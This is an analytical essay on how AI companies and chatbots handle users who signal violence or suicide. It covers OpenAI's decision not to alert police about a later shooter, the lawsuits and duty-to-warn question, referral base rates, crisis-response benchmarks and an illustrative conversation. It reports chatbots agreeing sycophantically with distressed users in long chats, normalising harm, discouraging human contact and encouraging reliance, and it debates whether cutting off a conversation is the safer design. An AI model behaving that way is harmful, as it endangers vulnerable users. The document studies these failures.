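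OpenAI could have kept the account open with tighter restrictions and had a reviewer read each new chat, but the model might still have helped her, and she might not have revealed anything more. A ban combined with a referral to the police avoids the risk of the model helping, and the police can keep investigating after the company can no longer see the user's chats.

When the evidence doesn't justify a referral, OpenAI could at least keep the case open after banning the user. A reviewer could set a date to look for new accounts and reread the old chats. To use invented figures, if 1,000 banned users a month fell into this group and each check took 15 minutes, that would be 250 hours of work a month, or fewer than two full-time employees. Even ten times as many cases wouldn't be a large cost for OpenAI.

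A parent, as well as the police, might have been able to intervene. The shooter was 17 at the time of the June 2025 chats, according to the suit that Tech Newsday describes. OpenAI had no parental alerts then, and only in July 2026 did it begin alerting parents with a linked account about violence-related bans. A parent can act without an arrest or a police record. But a parent may also be in danger, as the shooter's mother, one of the victims, was, so an alert about violence should explain when to call the police.

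In October 2026 OpenAI announced milder steps. According to *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. A pause could give reviewers time to read the history while the user still has a reason to return to the same account, but it does little good if it ends before anyone has looked.

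A ban can be temporary too, since OpenAI lets users appeal. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a separate suit in which a woman alleges that the company restored a man's account. She also says that it called her report of abuse "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action. The man was later charged with four felonies. If her account is accurate, OpenAI gave too little weight to a report from someone who knew the user and could supply context that a chat log lacks.

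### The lawsuits and the duty to warn

The legal dispute is about whether OpenAI had a duty to tell the police. Seven families sued in April 2026, the 30 survivors and witnesses followed on 2 September, and British Columbia and the local school board filed their own suit on 21 September. All 38 cases are in a federal court in California.

*B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) lists the province's eight claims. The first is that OpenAI negligently failed to warn the police. The province also claims that OpenAI let a user it had banned for violent misuse return to ChatGPT, aided the attack, and publicly promised to detect and refer threats but did so carelessly. The province wants to recover public costs, including policing, health care and a replacement for the school.

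The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", according to the complaint quoted in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). The RCMP, Canada's federal police force, would have had almost eight months to act. Whether a call would have prevented the attack depends on what officers could lawfully do about a teenager who had committed no known crime, and on whether they would have kept in touch with her after a first visit.

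The first claim relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. A patient had told a university psychotherapist that he intended to kill a young woman. The therapist told the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her two months later. The court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

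Unlike OpenAI, a therapist has met the patient, has clinical training and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week. The victim in Tarasoff was identifiable, and therapists' duties in California still centre on threats to reasonably identifiable people. Nothing OpenAI has disclosed shows that the shooter named a victim in June 2025. It is also hard to tell from text alone whether a stranger means what they write.

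These differences count most against a duty to find every dangerous user. They count less if trained staff had already read the chats and concluded the threat was credible, as the plaintiffs allege. A court could limit the duty to such cases. But then a company could avoid liability by reviewing less, so a law would also have to set a minimum standard for review.

OpenAI hasn't yet argued the merits in court. Weichel reports that the company asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. It also argued that the shooting involves the province's police, mental health care, firearms rules and schools. That is a reason to examine what those institutions did, but none of them could have acted on chats they had never seen. The province's attorney general replied that the decision not to report the user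 was made in the United States.

The court hasn't ruled on whether OpenAI owed a duty to warn. CP24 reports that on 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the chat logs to be released on 8 December, apart from the passages on weapons and a few other redactions. OpenAI had opposed the release, citing Canadian privacy law and a US statute, the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' messages. Corley found that the company hadn't shown that the statute applies to ChatGPT. Her finding concerns court records, but it may also make it harder for AI companies to argue that federal law prevents them from warning the police.

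Companies in Canada had no general duty to report troubling behaviour to the police at the time of the shooting. Global News reported in February 2026 that the country's privacy law didn't require it, and that Solomon was preparing several AI safety bills. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national reporting threshold because companies "cannot be trusted to set their own". Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, similarly told Bond that the people who check the safety systems also profit from the product. In September the province's attorney general was still urging federal ministers to change the Criminal Code so that humans can be held accountable for an AI system's actions.

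A legal threshold would make companies' decisions more consistent, but a badly chosen one can do harm. Tennessee's law on school threats led to the arrest of a 13-year-old girl over a joke. A better law might require companies to have someone with relevant training assess every credible threat, and to record their reasons for not referring one, without forcing them to report every violent sentence.

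### Privacy and the number of false referrals

People tell chatbots about violent thoughts they would never act on. Some have intrusive thoughts that frighten them, and others are angry at an abusive partner or writing a crime novel. As with crisis lines, fear of a police visit may keep people from seeking help. A private company that referred users to the police would also, in effect, be searching hundreds of millions of people's conversations on behalf of the police. O'Leary wrote that referral decisions are difficult partly because of the need to protect users' privacy.

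A recent case shows how a referral can harm the person reported. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release in August with an electronic bracelet. He denies guilt through his lawyer, who says OpenAI handed over the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The referral may well have protected a child. But if the lawyer is right, investigators couldn't see whether the chatbot had encouraged or even suggested the plans, which matters for judging what the man intended.

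False referrals are hard to avoid because attackers are rare. Suppose software flags 100 ChatGPT users who are planning an attack and 100,000 who aren't. If reviewers recognise 90% of the first group and dismiss 99% of the second, they will refer 90 attackers and 1,000 harmless people. Only about 8% of the people referred would be attackers, even though these reviewers are far more accurate than most of those in the experiments on automation bias.

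It is reasonable to consider 8% enough for a referral, because a massacre is so much worse than a needless enquiry, but this argument needs a limit. Someone who considers a missed attack 2,000 times as bad as a needless enquiry should refer anyone whose probability of attacking exceeds 1 in 2,001. The flagged users in the example average 1 in 1,001 before any review, so the police would get all 100,100 names. They couldn't investigate that many, so the names of the 100 attackers would wait in another queue.

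OpenAI refers very few users. Rijo reports over 200 referrals between July and September 2026, which is about one for every five million of OpenAI's more than one billion weekly users. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists only 28 emergency requests for data from governments in the first half of the year. The police seldom ask first, so they depend mainly on OpenAI deciding to tell them about a dangerous user in time.

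The figure of 200 isn't enough to judge whether the threshold is right, because OpenAI hasn't published how many cases its staff considered, how many referrals concerned real threats, or how the number compares with earlier quarters. OpenAI says the referrals help to disrupt violent plots and links to the Brazilian case as an example. But that referral came before the quarter began, since the man was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody and so must have been arrested around 20 June. OpenAI has promised a safety report with "relevant data" in early 2027, but hasn't committed to including error rates.

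### The accounts nobody has heard of

The public knows about the June 2025 decision because of what the user did eight months later. OpenAI may have banned hundreds of other people that year after equally alarming chats, and most or all of them may have harmed nobody. If there were 500 such accounts, OpenAI would have had to report the other 499 to the police under any rule that covered this one. The decision not to call looks much worse if there were only five. Altman apologized for not alerting the police to "the account that was banned in June" (quoted by Michigan Public, 2026), but his apology doesn't show how many others resembled it.

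If twelve employees reviewed this account and disagreed about it, as the plaintiffs allege, the case stood out at the time, because a service of that size can't have twelve people review each flag. The account should then be compared with the few that several employees wanted to report, not with the accounts of everyone who wrote something violent. This would weaken the base-rate objection considerably, because the reviewers had already done most of the filtering.

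Hindsight can also make interventions look more effective than they were. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) describes cases in which a chatbot had accelerated someone's violent planning and an intervention ended the danger before any violence. Some of those people might have given up anyway. The article also reports that OpenAI identified an account linked to the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University and gave information to the police, but only after the attack. A company that learns mainly from attacks will know much more about the dangers it missed than about its false alarms.

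The reassessment Solomon requested could supply the missing numbers. OpenAI could report how many of the year's flagged accounts meet the new criteria and, with help from the police, how many of those users later hurt someone. It could also give threat-assessment specialists the June 2025 chats mixed with those of banned users who harmed nobody, and ask which they would refer. The specialists must not know which user became the shooter, so OpenAI would need people who haven't read the chats the court is about to release.

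## What a chatbot should say when no human has arrived

A person in danger may still be writing to the chatbot before a reviewer has seen the flag or a friend has read the alert. Often no alert goes out, because the user never named a contact. The chatbot's next reply may then be the only help the person gets that night.

Almost everyone in the debate wants the chatbot's reply to include a crisis hotline, but they disagree about what should follow. Some think the chatbot should then stop discussing the crisis, while others think it should ask how serious the danger is, keep talking and help the person reach somebody.

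### The case for referring and stopping

A company can check a fixed hotline message in advance, but not a live conversation. Suppose 1% of a model's replies to suicidal people are harmful. Someone who gets 60 replies then has about a 45% chance of getting at least one harmful one, if the errors are independent. The real risk might rise faster if safeguards weaken during a long chat, as OpenAI has warned they can.

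Tests of long conversations support this worry. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) includes 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to lead a Google model into unsafe replies. The testers succeeded in 18, most often by getting the model to agree with things it should have questioned. Ordinary users don't set out to do this, so 18 in 20 isn't the normal failure rate. But a person in a suicidal crisis may push a model in the same direction without meaning to.

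Users also report harmful replies. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for emotional support. More than half (54%) remembered a chatbot normalising harmful behaviour, discouraging them from talking to other people or reinforcing an unfounded belief. Of the 21 who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital in the past year, 19 remembered such a reply. The people who most need a reliable chatbot may therefore get the worst replies, although nobody checked these memories against the chats.

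Dependence is a second reason to stop. A chatbot that comforts someone at 2 am may remove their reason to wake a friend. In the survey, people whose chatbot encouraged them to keep talking tended to rely on it more and to use it in place of human support. The correlations were weak (0.24 and 0.19), and lonelier people may simply have longer chats.

The third reason is liability, and the better version of it concerns users' trust rather than the company's self-protection. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) points out that clinicians accept a duty of care and legal rules about when they must act. A company that lets its chatbot behave like a counsellor, with nobody on duty behind it, encourages trust that it can't live up to. In the United States, users can also reach a trained person quickly, since the 988 Lifeline answers calls in under 40 seconds on average.

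### The case for staying in the conversation

All of this assumes that the person will call. In *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue that many won't, and that "avoidant" design leaves them with nothing. A teenager who mentions suicidal thoughts for the first time and gets a standard message may decide not to mention them again. Someone who has had a bad experience with a hotline learns only that the chatbot won't help either. Saltz and Leibowicz also consider that cutting off a conversation in a crisis may itself be harmful.

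Kaveladze and colleagues want chatbots to follow the example of community helpers, such as teachers and religious leaders, who have no clinical training but learn to recognise a crisis, ask about it directly, calm the person and connect them with support. A chatbot in this role would ask about the level of risk and stay engaged before and during a referral. It might help the user practise calling a crisis line, or look for a local support group if the user refuses to call. It would also admit its limits and recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the user objects. The proposal covers adults and older adolescents, with stricter limits for younger children.

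Crisis lines also put engagement first. But a crisis counsellor can ask a supervisor to send help, and a teacher can walk a student to the school nurse. A chatbot can have the same conversation but can do neither.

The paper is an argument, not an experiment, and its authors have interests in the outcome. Several work or have worked for Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot, and two work for LivingWorks, a company that trains people in suicide prevention. The paper also suggests that governments could protect developers from liability if their chatbots follow agreed guidelines. None of this makes the argument wrong, and refusing to engage also has commercial advantages.

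The dispute depends largely on two measurable facts: how many people use the number a chatbot gives them, and whether further conversation makes them more or less likely to contact a human.

### What people did after talking to a chatbot

Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. Afterwards, 60% took a step the researchers counted as positive. About 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. Another 16% went to sleep. All ten authors also co-wrote the later paper by Kaveladze and colleagues, so the two papers aren't independent.

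Nobody reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One respondent, frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", went to bed.

This is a serious problem for the view that giving people a number to call is enough, but 53 people are too few to show that referrals never work. If 5% of such users called, a sample of 53 would still contain no callers about 7% of the time. Yet 5% of the estimated 1.2 million ChatGPT users at risk each week would be 60,000 people. Only four of the 53 had gone to the chatbot while actively thinking about suicide, so the others may have had less reason to call.

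The 60% also doesn't show that the conversations helped, because the study had no comparison group and some of these people would have called their therapist in the morning anyway. Respondents came through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, an advocacy group, which probably attracts people who are used to looking for help.

Varadarajan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger group. People whose chatbot had more often suggested professional or crisis support were hardly more likely to have contacted a professional (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). Those whose chatbot had more often suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer had higher odds of having contacted someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00, 95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.49). The advice may have caused some of that contact, but chatbots may also suggest friends mainly to users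 who have mentioned having some.

The survey offers one reason why hotline numbers go unused. Asked why they had turned to AI, 62% of participants said they did not want to burden or worry another person, about twice as many as said they could not afford professional help. Most participants were already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. About one in five feared what might happen if they told a professional, including one whose husband had Alzheimer's disease and would have nobody to look after him if the participant went into hospital. A conversation might at least bring up that problem, which a phone number doesn't solve.

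### What people say they want

Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants to imagine someone telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts and a partial wish to act on them. Participants ranked six replies, which fall into two groups:

| Resources or handoff | Engagement |
|---|---|
| Show standard crisis resources immediately | Ask a few questions about safety and context, then give tailored resources |
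| Acknowledge the person, then show standard resources | Ask what help the person wants and stay present while offering options |
| Connect the person to a human immediately | Continue, and give resources only on request or if immediate danger becomes clear |

Respondents ranked acknowledging the person and then showing resources first overall. They were divided on connecting the person to a human immediately, with 21.8% ranking it first and 24.8% last. Random ranking would have produced about 17% for each.

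The researchers then calculated a preference score for each participant:

*score = average rank of the engagement replies − average rank of the resource or handoff replies*

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive score favours resources or handoff. The score can range from −3 to +3. It averaged +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with any, and +0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk.

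The score of +0.07 for people at high risk is almost exactly neutral. On average they favoured neither set of replies, so the result doesn't show that they reject human help. The score also combines a hotline number with an immediate connection to a person, which many people may view very differently. Still, the difference between the groups is large enough to matter to a designer. People who have never been suicidal may overestimate how welcome an automatic handoff would be.

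Varadarajan and colleagues acknowledge that participants' preference for a reply doesn't prove that it helps. Participants judged an imaginary conversation and probably weren't in crisis at the time. All had used AI for support in the past year, which leaves out people who tried it once and gave up, and anyone who died. Someone who wants to avoid intervention may also prefer the reply least likely to prevent a death.

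In the survey, participants who had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported about the same benefits from AI as the others, but more harmful behaviour by the chatbot and more reliance on it. A company that measured only how helpful people found the conversation would miss these differences.

Preferences also matter because a reply can't help somebody who has closed the app. To find out what helps, a company could randomly give users one of two replies that clinicians consider acceptable, for example one with a direct question and one without, and count how many people press the button to call a hotline. If 2% normally press it, about 3,800 people in each group would be enough to detect a rise to 3%. That is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's weekly users at risk, although a call is only a step towards the outcome that matters.

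### How well chatbots respond

Chatbots have improved since the early tests. In 2025, Pichowicz and colleagues sent increasingly serious suicidal messages to 29 chatbots, many of them mental health apps. None met the researchers' criteria for an adequate response. Fifteen met a looser standard, and the other 14 met neither. The products and the models behind them have changed so much since then that these results are mainly of historical interest.

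The most thoroughly checked test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk is VERA-MH, from Spring Health, a company that sells mental health care to employers. One language model plays a user with a set personality and level of risk, and another judges the chatbot's side of the conversation. The rubric has five parts: whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it, guides the person to human care, is supportive, and stays within the limits of what an AI should do. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, reported scores close to the top for GPT-5 and two Claude models, but found that the judging model was more lenient than clinicians. They rewrote the rubric as a series of narrow questions, most of which the judge answers yes or no.

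*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, by Bentley, Belli and colleagues, then compared the judge with six clinicians on 90 simulated conversations. The chatbots were GPT-4o (2024), GPT-5 (2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (2025). On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, and the judge agreed with their majority view at 0.81, which is good for such a subjective task. However, all six clinicians worked for Spring Health, and when two of them disagreed, most often one saw best practice where the other saw a high potential for harm. The judge also failed to give the harshest rating in 15% to 23% of the cases where the clinicians gave it, depending on which model served as judge.

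The chatbots' main weakness was failing to check whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe, which clinicians found in 53% of ratings. They found that the chatbot had overlooked or ignored signs of risk in only 1.5%. In about 15%, they marked it down for not directing the user to a specific, valid crisis service that was open around the clock.

*DistressBench* covers newer models and finds a similar gap between recognising a crisis and acting on it. Clinicians wrote 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, with a list of weighted criteria for each. Across 25 models available in 2026, the median model met 71.4% of the weighted criteria, and the best, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4%. Reference answers that clinicians prepared scored 98.7%, but a language model first drafted them from the scoring criteria, so this score doesn't measure how well a clinician would do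 unaided.

In 35% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one action that the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular service. Only 5.5% of those conversations, or about 2% of all the fully recognised crises, never offered a route to a human. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria on avoiding harmful content but only 46% of those on calming the person down. These results weaken the case for stopping, because the typical failure in short conversations was too little help rather than harmful advice. They don't resolve the worry about long conversations, since nearly all of the multi-turn conversations on the main list had just three messages from the user.

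Other evidence suggests that a chatbot can combine free conversation with fixed rules. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* tested a safety layer that reads each message in context, checks apparent danger a second time and then gives the chatbot a protocol to follow. The share of responses that psychologists would consider a proper escalation rose from an estimated 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat, and from 28% to 88% for Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model. The company behind the study, Sword Health, sells digital health care, and the users were simulated. The estimates are also imprecise, and the gain for GPT-5-chat could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 50 percentage points. Even so, the results suggest that instructions can correct much of the failure to act.

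Researchers don't agree on whether staying in the conversation should count for or against a chatbot. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) reports that 14% of replies in one study "still" encouraged the user to continue interacting, wording that suggests this is a fault. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises* found that Claude and Grok 3 usually invited further dialogue, while four other models rarely or never did. Sentio declined to say which was better, because continuing might buy time until a human responds, but stopping might be more responsible for a system that can't ensure anyone's safety. A developer could therefore raise a chatbot's score on one test by making it do the opposite of what another test rewards.

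### Testing the wait itself

*VERA-MH*, *DistressBench* and the Sword Health study don't simulate waiting for a responder. In *DistressBench*, the user's messages are fixed in advance, so the user can't react to a bad reply, and only the chatbot's last reply is scored. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe a newer version of *VERA-MH* with 100 simulated users and conversations of up to 30 turns. That version scores only the chatbot's text, not pop-ups, timers or any escalation to a human outside the chat.

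The closest thing to a published result on interim behaviour comes from Spring Health, whose product passes users at risk to a clinician. In *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI*, Mathew reports that the product's VERA-MH score rose from 76 to 82 after the company improved what the chatbot does in the seconds between detecting a risk and the handoff. Spring Health helped write that test. The score also doesn't show how long users waited or whether a clinician came, and a reply that works for a few seconds may not be enough if the user waits an hour.

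A proper test would need to track time and include a responder who might not turn up. The simulated user could learn that a friend will get a message, ask 20 minutes later whether anyone has read it, and become more distressed when nobody replies. The judge would count false assurances, repeated hotline messages and any advice that becomes unsafe as the wait goes on. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) already rates the user's danger at every turn of a 20-turn conversation, and the same kind of rating would show whether the danger increases during the wait.

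VERA-MH would be a convenient starting point, because its code is public and evaluating one chatbot costs about $220. Its simulated users can already leave a conversation that seems unlikely to give them more useful information, and many left in apparent frustration. But clinicians in the validation study gave the realism of their writing a median rating of 3 out of 5, so people who have been through a crisis should help write the new simulated users.

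### What the law requires

New York and California have led the way in regulating companion chatbots, which can sustain something like a relationship with a user. Under New York's law, in effect since November 2025, operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and must refer the user to a crisis service when they detect either. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and to publish it on their websites. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service when they express suicidal thoughts.

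Both laws require the hotline message, but they don't forbid the chatbot from continuing the conversation. They set no time limit for a human to respond and don't require the operator to find out whether the user reached anyone, so an operator can comply even if every user ignores the number.

From July 2027, California operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That figure will show how often chatbots detect a crisis, correctly or not. But a chatbot that repeats the hotline message ten times to an annoyed user will seem more active than one that persuades the user to phone a sister. Reporting how many users opened the link or started a call would be more useful, as far as operators can count this without collecting more private information.

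Users can sue under the California law for at least $1,000 per violation if they suffer harm, whereas in New York the attorney general enforces the rules. A company that fears being sued has good reason to show the number every time and less reason to try a longer conversation that might go wrong. Kaveladze and colleagues proposed their safe harbour to solve this problem. Such protection would be reasonable only if the company had to prove how its chatbot performs in long conversations.

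### An example conversation

The following example is an untested illustration. At 1 am, a woman in the United States writes to a general-purpose chatbot that she is thinking about suicide and that part of her wants to go through with it. The software flags the message, but no reviewer has seen it yet.

The chatbot starts by acknowledging what she wrote: "I'm really glad you told me. That sounds like a lot to carry on your own tonight." In the same reply, it tells her that she can call or text 988 at any hour. Participants in the survey ranked this order first, but their ranking shows only what they preferred, not whether it is safer. The reply also satisfies both state laws.

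It then asks directly, "Have you done anything to hurt yourself tonight, or do you think you might?" 988 counsellors must also ask about this, and the VERA-MH rubric requires at least one clear question. Nobody has shown that the question helps as much when a chatbot asks it, but the answer determines what should come next. If she has already hurt herself, she needs an ambulance, and the chatbot should urge her to call 911 immediately.

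She replies that she hasn't done anything but doesn't trust herself tonight. The chatbot suggests that she move away from anything she might use to hurt herself, or go to a room with someone else in it. Clinicians using the VERA-MH rubric look for this advice when the danger is immediate.

The chatbot then offers to connect her with someone. She doesn't want to call 988 because she is afraid that the police will come. The chatbot can't truthfully promise that they won't, but it can tell her that counsellors send help without consent on only a small share of calls, when they believe that a life is in immediate danger. This may not reassure her, but she is more likely to trust the next suggestion if the answer was honest. In the survey, honesty about uncertainty and limitations ranked highest among seven qualities that people wanted from a chatbot, and warmth ranked last.

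The chatbot then asks whether she would feel safe talking to anyone, and she mentions her sister but doesn't want to wake her. It offers a short message she could send: "I'm having a really bad night. Can you call me?" Suggesting a friend or relative has been linked to later contact, which supports this step but doesn't prove that the suggestion caused the contact. The wording of the message is a guess at how to make the request feel like less of a burden. Asking who feels safe also keeps the chatbot from sending her to someone who might be part of the problem.

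After she messages her sister, the chatbot stays in the conversation and says, "We can keep writing while you wait for her. If she hasn't answered in ten minutes, let's think of someone else you could call." This recommendation is mostly judgement, because the evidence on whether a chatbot should stay is divided. The ten-minute limit gives the conversation a purpose and a fallback. The chatbot shouldn't promise to always be there or to keep everything secret, because people who remembered promises of confidentiality tended to rely on AI more. It also shouldn't repeat the hotline number in every reply, but should mention it again if the sister doesn't answer or the danger grows.

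At some point she asks whether anyone else knows. The right answer depends on what has happened outside the chat:

| What the system knows | What the chatbot can truthfully tell her |
|---|---|
| Nobody will review the chat or get an alert | "I haven't alerted anyone, and I can't call anyone for you." |
| A flag is waiting for review | "Someone at the company may read this chat, but I don't know when. Please don't wait for them." |
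| An alert has gone to a contact she named earlier | "Your friend was sent a message at 1:10. I don't know if he has seen it." |
| The contact has replied | "Your friend has answered and says he's calling you now." |

In this case the second answer is the true one. No experiment has tested these sentences, but a false assurance can be worse than none, because she may stop looking for help if she believes it is coming. A language model can't work out from the conversation which answer is true, so the company has to connect the model to the alert system and update it when something changes. Without that connection, the chatbot should say that it doesn't know.

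At 1:20 her sister calls. The chatbot tells her to pick up, and doesn't ask her anything else while they talk.
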